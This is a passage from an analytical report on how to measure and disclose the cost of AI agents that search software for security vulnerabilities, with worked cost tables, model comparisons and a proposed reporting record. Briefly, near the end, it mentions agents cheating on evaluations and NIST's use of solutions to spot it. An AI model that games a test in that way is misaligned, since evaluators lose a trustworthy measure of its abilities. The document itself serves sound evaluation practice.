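If a search costs *S* and produces *N* reports, each costing *w* to check, and *V* of them are real, then

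cost per validated finding = (*S* + *wN*) / *V*.

A cheap scanner with many false alarms can therefore cost more overall than an expensive one with few. The next table applies Contrast's $36 per finding to its test of three scanners on a 50,000-line application.

| Scanner | Findings | Tokens | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | $3 | $1,296 | $1,299 |
| Specialised agents, Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | $50 | $288 | $338 |
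| Claude Security, Opus 4.7 | 19 | $236 | $684 | $920 |

The simple prompt has by far the lowest token cost but the highest total cost. It also missed the two clearest real bugs, which both of the other scanners found. On this application, the specialised agents cut the total cost by about three-quarters. Contrast nevertheless concludes that better AI shifts the cost without reducing it. It bases this on the larger application, where it projected a total of $65,000 to $150,000 for the specialised agents from a partial run.

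Automated checking may lower these costs. Elastic, a software company, says its system triages a typical bug-bounty report for about $2 and agrees with human engineers 85% of the time. At that price, checking all 3,560 findings would cost about $7,100. But an agreement rate doesn't show how many real bugs the system dismisses. If only 10% of reports were real, a system that rejected everything would agree with the engineers 90% of the time. Contrast had a panel of three models check 523 findings, and its engineers judged half of those the panel accepted to be false.

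### Diminishing returns

An agent that searches the same program repeatedly finds the easy bugs early and then keeps finding them again. If one run finds bug *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the expected number of distinct bugs after *n* independent runs is

*F*(*n*) = Σ (1 − (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>).

Suppose a hypothetical program has 20 bugs. Each run has a 50% chance of finding each of four easy bugs, a 5% chance of finding each of six harder ones, and a 0.5% chance of finding each of the remaining ten. A run costs $20.

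| Runs | Total cost | Distinct bugs expected | Average cost per bug | Cost per extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 2.4 | $9 | $9 |
| 10 | $200 | 6.9 | $29 | $40 |
| 100 | $2,000 | 13.9 | $144 | $257 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 19.9 | $1,003 | $2,990 |

For the same agent and program, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would report a cost of $29 per bug, and one who stopped after a thousand would report $1,003. A cost per bug therefore can't be compared across reports without the number of runs, just as a success rate can't be compared without the budget. Böhme and Falk's 2020 study of fuzzing on almost 300 programs found the same pattern. Doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within a fixed time takes exponentially more machines.

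Evaluators can use the number of findings that appeared in only one run to estimate whether another run is worthwhile. In Contrast's three repeated runs, 49% of the roughly 35 distinct findings appeared in only one run. On average, each run contributed about six findings that the other two did not report, and a fourth run would probably add slightly fewer. Contrast treats this inconsistency as a defect, which it is for anyone tracking the state of a program over time. For a search, it also means that one run does not report everything the scanner can, although the findings were unchecked and many of the new ones would be false.

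The order of the runs also affects the shape of the curve. Anthropic's agents rank files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs and search the top-ranked files first, so their returns should fall partly because later files are less promising. Shuffling the runs afterwards and averaging over many orders would remove that effect and show the returns from an unprioritised search. A report that shows only one curve should keep the original order, because a buyer would pay for the runs in that order.

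Earlier searches also leave fewer bugs to find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that curl's maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos found its one low-severity flaw. Mythos may be little better than those scanners at finding bugs, or the scanners may have left few for it to find. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations only by running Mythos and the scanners on the same earlier version of the code.

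A rising vulnerability count can also reflect higher spending. Across 21 organisations, many of them with access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious published vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so the rise doesn't show how many more bugs the model finds on a fixed budget.

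### Three models on the same libraries

In November 2026 the security company Echo compared three models on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, using its own scaffold and the same validation process for all. Infosecurity Magazine reports the results. The last column of the table gives the cost per finding that passed automated validation.

| Model | Passes | Cost | Time | Cost per pass |
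|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 25 | $303 | 198 minutes | $12.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | $30 | 24 minutes | $3.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | $22 | 174 minutes | $2.44 |

Mythos leads on the number of passes and GLM-5.3 on price, but each model searched each library only once, so the test doesn't establish either ranking. On one Java library, GPT-5.6 Sol had six of the seven passes, so Mythos had at most one. On the other, GLM-5.3 had six passes that the other models missed. A comparison on either library alone could have put a different model first.

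The passes may not all be separate bugs, because Echo could credit the same issue to more than one model. Echo also tested only findings rated High or Critical, and the models' severity ratings varied widely. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw Critical, Mythos rated it High, GPT-5.6 Sol classed it as documented behaviour, and the automated validation rated it Low. The filter favours models that overrate severity, because more of their findings are tested, and it excludes real bugs that a more cautious model rates lower. One previously known flaw never reached validation because Mythos had rated it Medium.

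The costs reflect Echo's access terms, so another buyer might pay different prices. Mythos would need to be 80% cheaper to match GLM-5.3's cost per pass, which would be a large discount. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 is much smaller, and with eight passes against nine, chance could easily reverse it.

Echo also didn't test what repeated runs of the cheaper models would add. Thirteen rounds with GLM-5.3 would cost $286, slightly less than one with Mythos. They would find nine issues in total if every round found the same nine, or about 25 if each round found 64% as many new ones as the one before. Mixing models may do better than repeating one, because they seem to find different issues. Of 121 distinct potential issues in Echo's test, 100 were flagged by only one model and one was flagged by all three. In SRLabs' test, four models together reported 53 categories of vulnerability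 but had only two in common. Most of this disagreement involves unvalidated findings, though, and false alarms would naturally overlap less than real bugs.

Hacktron has data on repeated runs for only two bugs, both of which let an attacker bypass the login check in oauth2-proxy, a widely used gateway for web applications. The company ran each model six to ten times in its own scaffold and counted how often the model reported each bug. The table shows how many runs, at those rates, would give at least a 90% chance of finding each bug separately.

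| Model | Flaw A | Flaw B | Runs needed | Token cost | Findings to check, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 | $158 | 520 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 | $60 | 150 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 | $30 | 1,470 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 22 | $62 | 1,720 |

Three runs of GPT-5.4 mini easily beat two of Opus on token cost, which supports Hacktron's argument for running small models repeatedly. Including the cost of checking findings favours GPT-5.4, which produces only about 30 per run. The last column is an upper limit because some findings would recur from run to run, but even a single run of GPT-5.4 mini produces about 490.

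The success rates are uncertain. One success in ten runs of GPT-5.4 nano is compatible with needing anywhere from four runs to about 900. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed flaw A in all ten of its runs, and it may be that no number of repeats would uncover it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite found one flaw in nine of its ten runs and the other in all ten, for $3.70 each, but Hacktron suspects it unintentionally tuned its prompts to that model.

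### Recognising a bug and finding one

A model can look as good as a much more expensive one if it is given the vulnerable code. AISLE, which runs its own AI bug-finding system, made such a comparison soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's chief scientist, Fort, gave eight inexpensive models the function containing a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had found, and explained where the function's data came from. All eight identified the flaw, including the smallest, which used 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost 11 cents per million tokens. One of the eight worked out the whole chain of errors behind the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

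These results show that small models can recognise such flaws, but Mythos also had to choose where to look. The OpenBSD campaign took about a thousand runs largely because nobody knew which file mattered. AISLE's test begins after that work, so its token cost is comparable to that of the last step in Anthropic's search, not to the $20,000 total. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan, but argues that a good scaffold can narrow the search in the same way.

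The test also provides little information about false alarms, which matter far more in a search than in a test on one function. A critic pointed this out, as did a commenter on the forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. Fort responded to the critic by giving six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function. Each model had identified the original flaw in all three of its runs, but the models also declared the repaired code vulnerable in 12 of 18 runs. If one function in 10,000 contains such a flaw, a scan of 10,000 functions at these rates would produce one real finding and about 6,700 false alarms, which would cost $240,000 to check at Contrast's rate. The true number of false alarms should be lower because ordinary functions look less suspicious than one that has just had a flaw repaired, but a test on a single vulnerable function can't show by how much.

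Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured the effect of narrowing the search. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the FreeBSD function eight times each, and they identified the flaw in all 24 attempts. Given the whole file, they named the right function as their main finding in only two of 24 attempts. Even the whole file is a large hint, because the FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files.

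Results on the OpenBSD flaw depended just as strongly on the set-up. Opus 4.6 missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. In Vidoc Security's replication, *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed every time, The Decoder reports.

AISLE's follow-up, Fort's *System Over Model*, comes closer to a fair test. It describes a simple program that fed every file in the FreeBSD kernel to GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, and had the same model filter the results, which left hundreds of candidates. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with help from coding assistants, and several turned out to be real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team began investigating a memory error that had been in the code for about 26 years. The FreeBSD scan, an OpenBSD scan and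 all the related experiments cost less than $100 in API fees.

This is good evidence that cheap models can find new bugs in a large codebase without being told where to look, but it doesn't show that they can match Mythos for a hundredth of the price. Fort tested the original FreeBSD flaw separately, on the one file that contained it, and GPT-5.4 nano found it in two of three runs. He doesn't say whether the flaw would have ranked among the 30 to 40 candidates he reviewed. The $100 also excludes his time. At Contrast's figure of half an hour per review, 35 reviews would cost $1,260, and judging a kernel bug usually takes longer.

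Fort later used public vulnerability records to compare AISLE with Anthropic. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he counts three vulnerabilities for each company in one FreeBSD release cycle. In an OpenSSL release, he counts five for AISLE and one for Anthropic, which he says AISLE had already reported. These counts come from real searches and show that AISLE's system is competitive at finding bugs that maintainers accept, but they don't show what either company spent. A matched comparison would give both systems the same unpatched version of a codebase, with no hints, and plot the number of distinct confirmed bugs each finds against the combined cost of searching and checking.

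## What a comparable report must disclose

Readers can match two results by cost only if both evaluators state what they spent, how many attempts they made and what they counted as a success. Many leave out even simpler details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. This figure may overstate the problem, because the results came from a shared database, and evaluators may have published settings that nobody copied into it.

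Readers can rarely check one organisation's figure against another's. In one study, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had measured the same pair, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes the consequence for people working on agents, who see two papers give different scores for the same model on the same benchmark and cannot tell whether the scaffold, settings, task selection or grading software caused the difference.

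### A minimal record

The table lists the fields that a report on vulnerability-finding needs. An asterisk marks the five that no report can omit.

| Field | What readers can't work out without it |
|---|---|
| Tasks and validation test* | Whether a success is a captured flag, a crash or a confirmed new bug |
| Model version and date* | Which model earned the score, and whether a rerun would test the same one |
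| Reasoning effort | Whether two results for one model are comparable |
| Safeguards and refusals | How many failures were refusals |
| Scaffold version and tuning history | How much of a lead is due to the model, and what a success costs once tuning is included |
| Tools and internet access | Whether the agent could have looked up the answer |
| Hints given | How much of the search the agent did itself |
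| Budget and stopping rule* | How many failures more money might have turned into successes |
| Attempts per task and how they were combined* | The success rate of a single attempt |
| Total spend, failures included* | The cost per success |
| Tokens by type | The bill at another date or from another seller |
| Price list and its date | Whether a difference in cost is only a difference in prices |
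| Human help | What the agent achieved alone, and the cost of the labour |

Readers can often manage without one of the other eight items. For instance, if a company keeps its scaffold secret, readers can still compare its whole system with another. If any of the five is missing, they can usually calculate a range at best.

The model entry should also name the provider. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, which can change its capabilities.

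A report should state the reasoning effort setting, because readers can't otherwise tell whether it raised or lowered the score. The Network says that higher effort generally improves performance, but *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) found that it lowered accuracy in most of its runs, on tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service.

### The record for an invented evaluation

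Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on known flaws in open-source software. The completed record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks and validation test | 50 known memory errors; the input must crash the old version and not the repaired one |
| Model version and date | Model M, release of 1 September 2026, through its maker's API; runs on 12–14 October |
| Reasoning effort | High |
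| Safeguards and refusals | Standard safeguards; 12 attempts ended in refusal |
| Scaffold version and tuning history | Open-source scaffold, version 2.3; 40 engineer-hours and $900 of test runs on 15 other flaws |
| Tools and internet access | Command line, debugger and Python; no internet |
| Hints given | One paragraph describing each flaw, with no file names |
| Budget and stopping rule | $5 per attempt, which the agent didn't know; no limit on time or turns |
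| Attempts per task and how they were combined | Four per task; 70 of 200 attempts succeeded, and 28 of 50 tasks had at least one success |
| Total spend, failures included | $632: $112 on successes and $520 on failures, 90 of which reached the limit. Five further attempts, lost to container crashes, cost $9 |
| Tokens by type | 1,560 million read from cache, 32 million written to cache, 8 million output |
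| Price list and its date | Maker's public list, 12 October 2026: $0.20, $5 and $20 per million for those three types |
| Human help | None during the attempts; six hours reading failed transcripts afterwards |

From these entries, a reader can calculate a single-attempt success rate of 35%, an average cost of $3.16 per attempt and a cost per success of $9.03. Because the limit cut off 90 attempts, a larger budget could raise the success rate to 80% at most. If the maker halved the price of output, the same tokens would cost $552, or $7.89 per success. At the original price, adding the $900 of tuning runs raises the cost per success to $21.89, not counting engineers' pay.

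The evaluator could also publish a much more flattering summary, "solves 56% of tasks at $3.16 per attempt". Both numbers are correct, but pairing them is misleading because 56% is the success rate with four attempts per task, while $3.16 is the cost of one attempt. A reader who divided $3.16 by 0.56 would get $5.64 per success, well below the true $9.03.

A file with one row per attempt is also worth attaching. Each row would give the task, the outcome, why the attempt ended, the tokens by type, and the amount spent by the time the agent first succeeded. For this evaluation, the file would have 200 rows. Readers could use it to plot success against budget for any cap up to $5, or to recalculate the results without the refusals.

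### Auditing an incomplete report

Readers can sometimes recover a missing field from the numbers around it. pwnkit's *Cost per Flag* (2026) is a good test, because the developers of this automated hacking agent publish more about cost than most and argue that a success rate without a dollar figure is half a result. They ran the agent with GPT-5.4 on the XBOW web-hacking puzzles and reported these figures:

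| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 93 of 95 (97.9%) |
| Cost per run | $0.48 ($0.478 in the ledger) |
| Cost per flag | $5.20 |
| Total spend | $483.75 |

They describe the test as "single-shot, with three retries per challenge" and a $5 ceiling.

A comparable report must first define its cost measures. pwnkit defines cost per run as the average cost of one attempt at one puzzle, and cost per flag as total spend divided by verified solves. The cost per flag matches its definition, since $483.75 divided by 93 solves is $5.20. Dividing the same total by the cost per run, $0.478, gives about 1,012 runs, or nearly 11 for each puzzle solved. If each puzzle had been attempted only once, the cost per run would have been $5.09.

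The stated limits can't account for so many runs. One attempt and three retries at each of 95 puzzles make at most 380 runs. A $5 limit per puzzle would also have capped the total at $475, less than the agent spent. Most likely, the figures pool many rounds of testing. The developers' software reads all the saved results from a window of 200 automated test jobs and groups them by model, so a puzzle probably counts as solved if any saved run solved it.

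The single-attempt success rate is therefore lower than 97.9%, but the published figures don't show by how much. If all the puzzles were equally hard, an agent that succeeded in about 30% of attempts would solve 98% of the puzzles within 11 attempts. The rate could also be above 90%, because the agent may have solved the same easy puzzles in every round. Readers therefore can't tell whether pwnkit is better or worse than plain Codex with GPT-5.5, which averaged 92.3% in single passes over the same benchmark.

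Pooling affects the cost figure in the opposite direction. The $5.20 is the cost of every run divided by the number of different puzzles solved, so a second success on the same puzzle adds to the cost but not to the count. The cost per success could be anywhere from about 48 cents, if nearly every run found a flag, to $5.20, if no puzzle was solved more than once. The developers also estimate that a sweep of all 104 XBOW puzzles would cost roughly $540, but at 48 cents a run, one attempt at each would cost about $50.

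The results omit nine of the 104 puzzles without explanation. If the agent failed all nine, it solved 89% of the full set.

The missing numbers probably exist, since pwnkit logs input, output and cached tokens separately for every run, and its developers refer readers to a methodology page for the per-attempt success rate. They also say that anyone who reports the best of several runs must disclose how many there were. Adding the numbers of total and successful runs to the headline would answer nearly all of these questions.

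### What existing guidance asks for

In March 2026, AISI published its results on larger budgets and called for evaluators to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a tight limit. It noted that only some organisations did so. These four limits cover the budget field but not the amount actually spent.

The US standards agency NIST gives more detail in a draft called AI 800-2, whose practices are voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft treats the scaffold, the agent's limits on tokens, time and cost, and the stopping conditions as settings of the evaluation. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2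 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends documenting such settings, suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each task as well as totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, also mentions a margin of error on each score and care over internet access.

The Princeton researchers think the draft is too lax about repeated attempts, which it presents mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They run every task five times and want evaluators to report how much each task's outcomes vary.

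A report that uses weighted tokens has to give the weights, because its token budget is ambiguous without them. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language article on the draft, cites a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output. The 100-turn attempt priced earlier used 10.15 million unweighted tokens, about 20 times that limit. If each token is weighted by its price, with new input at the ordinary rate counting as one, the same attempt used only about 1 million, or twice the limit.

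The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its own guidance in July. It asks evaluators to record these fields, among others:

- the model version, provider and exact version of the evaluation code
- reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on
- the number of trials and how the evaluator combined them
- which settings the evaluator tried and discarded, and why

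It also recommends tuning on different tasks from those used for the final score. Its recommendations cover most of the minimal record, but it doesn't tell evaluators to record total spend. It formally excludes agents from its scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them.

Kapoor and Stroebl rely less on forms. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Princeton project whose *Cybench* frontier appeared earlier, runs agents through one standard evaluation harness and publishes all the logs. They made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Readers can check the complete logs for details that the evaluator didn't think to include in a form.

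Companies disclose less about their own models. Irregular names two exceptions among system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the average cost of all trials and of successful trials on *CyberGym*, and an update to the card for GPT-5.2 gives the average cost per success on Irregular's own challenges.

Both models date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what companies publish now. AISI wrote in mid-2026 that leading providers were adopting sound evaluation and reporting practices, but it did not say which fields they disclose. However, the June 2026 comparison by Reuel and colleagues found that where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none. That comparison included benchmarks of every kind and did not cover costs.

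McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up STREAM, a detailed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities in model documents, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Security evaluators could adapt it by adding fields for budget and spending.

### Objections to disclosure

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, says that disclosure norms will differ between evaluators, but that all of them should share enough for others to interpret their results accurately. There is disagreement about how much information that requires.

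Companies have some legitimate secrets. A vendor may have spent years on its scaffold, and a large customer may have promised not to reveal its discount. pwnkit points out that an evaluator on private pricing can't publish a reproducible cost without revealing the price. Multiplying token counts by public list prices avoids that problem. A rival could still learn something from the token counts about how a scaffold works, such as how heavily it relies on cached text. A company worried about this could publish only the total at list prices. The five essential fields don't include prompts or code, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the number of attempts.

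The misuse objection is stronger for transcripts than for numbers. A transcript of a successful search may contain a working attack on unpatched software. Even for old puzzles, published solutions may enter the training data of later models and spoil the test. NIST's advice on cheating by agents asks evaluators to share either transcripts or information on how they configured the test and reviewed the results. It also suggests releasing solutions only on request. NIST had used such solutions, including write-ups of the *Cybench* puzzles, to help AI reviewers spot cheating, so withholding them from everyone would also do harm.

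The file with one row per attempt contains no exploits, so it is much safer to release. It might show attackers which model offers the best value, but they could probably learn this from a few cheap tests of their own. A government lab working with unreleased models or disabled safeguards has more reason for caution.

Testing at large budgets is expensive, but reporting what the tests cost adds little expense because the provider already bills for every token. Objections about expense often conflate the two. Even full logs are a manageable size, with those of Kapoor and Stroebl containing 2.5 billion tokens, or very roughly 10 gigabytes of text.

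The greater expense is staff time. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists and forms duplicate work and that few evaluators have adopted them. They prefer to extract the information automatically and accept incomplete records. Automation makes it more likely that the numbers exist, but someone still has to label them correctly. Pwnkit recalculates its costs after every round of tests, but its developers still presented what looks like a pooled result as single-shot. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which items an evaluator with little money should prioritize. The five essential fields are a reasonable answer, because an evaluator has to know all of them to run the test.

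Disclosure doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing a convenient budget. In the earlier example of two invented models, each maker could honestly disclose its budget while reporting only the spending level at which its own model leads. A company can also have an incentive to report a low score. If it has promised stricter safeguards above some level of hacking ability, it may prefer a budget at which its model stays below that level.

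Fixing the budget in advance removes most of this freedom. The Network considers preregistration best practice, in which evaluators document, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model. Preregistration also guards against lucky results. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good agents at five budgets, and each comparison has a 2.5% risk of wrongly showing the evaluator's preferred agent ahead. The risk of at least one such error could be as high as 12.5%, against 2.5% if the evaluator had committed to one budget. Readers can rely on preregistration only if the evaluator published the plan or left a copy with someone independent.

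A budget fixed in advance may be too small for a new model. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it sets by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder as compute increases. Instead of a fixed number, an evaluator could preregister a rule of that kind, such as doubling the budget until a doubling adds less than one percentage point, up to a stated maximum. Publishing the whole curve up to that maximum gives the evaluator even less room to select which results to report.

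### Reading a report with gaps

Many reports will still lack some of these fields, but readers can often draw a limited conclusion from what is there.

| Missing field | What still follows |
|---|---|
| Budget | The agent can solve at least this share of the tasks |
| Number of attempts | The single-attempt rate is no higher than the share of tasks solved |
| Total spend | The cost per success is at most the cap per attempt divided by the single-attempt rate |
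| Refusals | The successes are real, but the failures say little about ability |
| Scaffold | The result applies to the whole system, not to the model |
| Validation test | The count is of reports, not of bugs |

The third row applies to Anthropic's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on *CyberGym*. With a limit of $2 per flaw and a success rate of 28.9%, the cost per success was at most about $6.92.

A dollar figure alone is a poor guide to how many tokens an evaluation used. At list prices for Claude Opus 5.5, $10 buys half a million output tokens or 50 million tokens read from the cache, so a reader who wants to match results by tokens is left with a hundredfold range.

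Sometimes the limits are enough to rank two systems. Suppose one evaluator reports that an agent solved 60% of a set of tasks in single attempts capped at $2. Another reports that a second agent solved 45% of the same tasks, under the same test for success, at an average total cost of $5 per task, but doesn't give the number of attempts. The first agent ranks higher however many attempts the second one made, because it solved more tasks for less money. If the second agent had solved 70%, the two reports wouldn't be enough to rank them. The second agent might be stronger, or it might be weaker but have had five tries at each task, and only its evaluator could say which.
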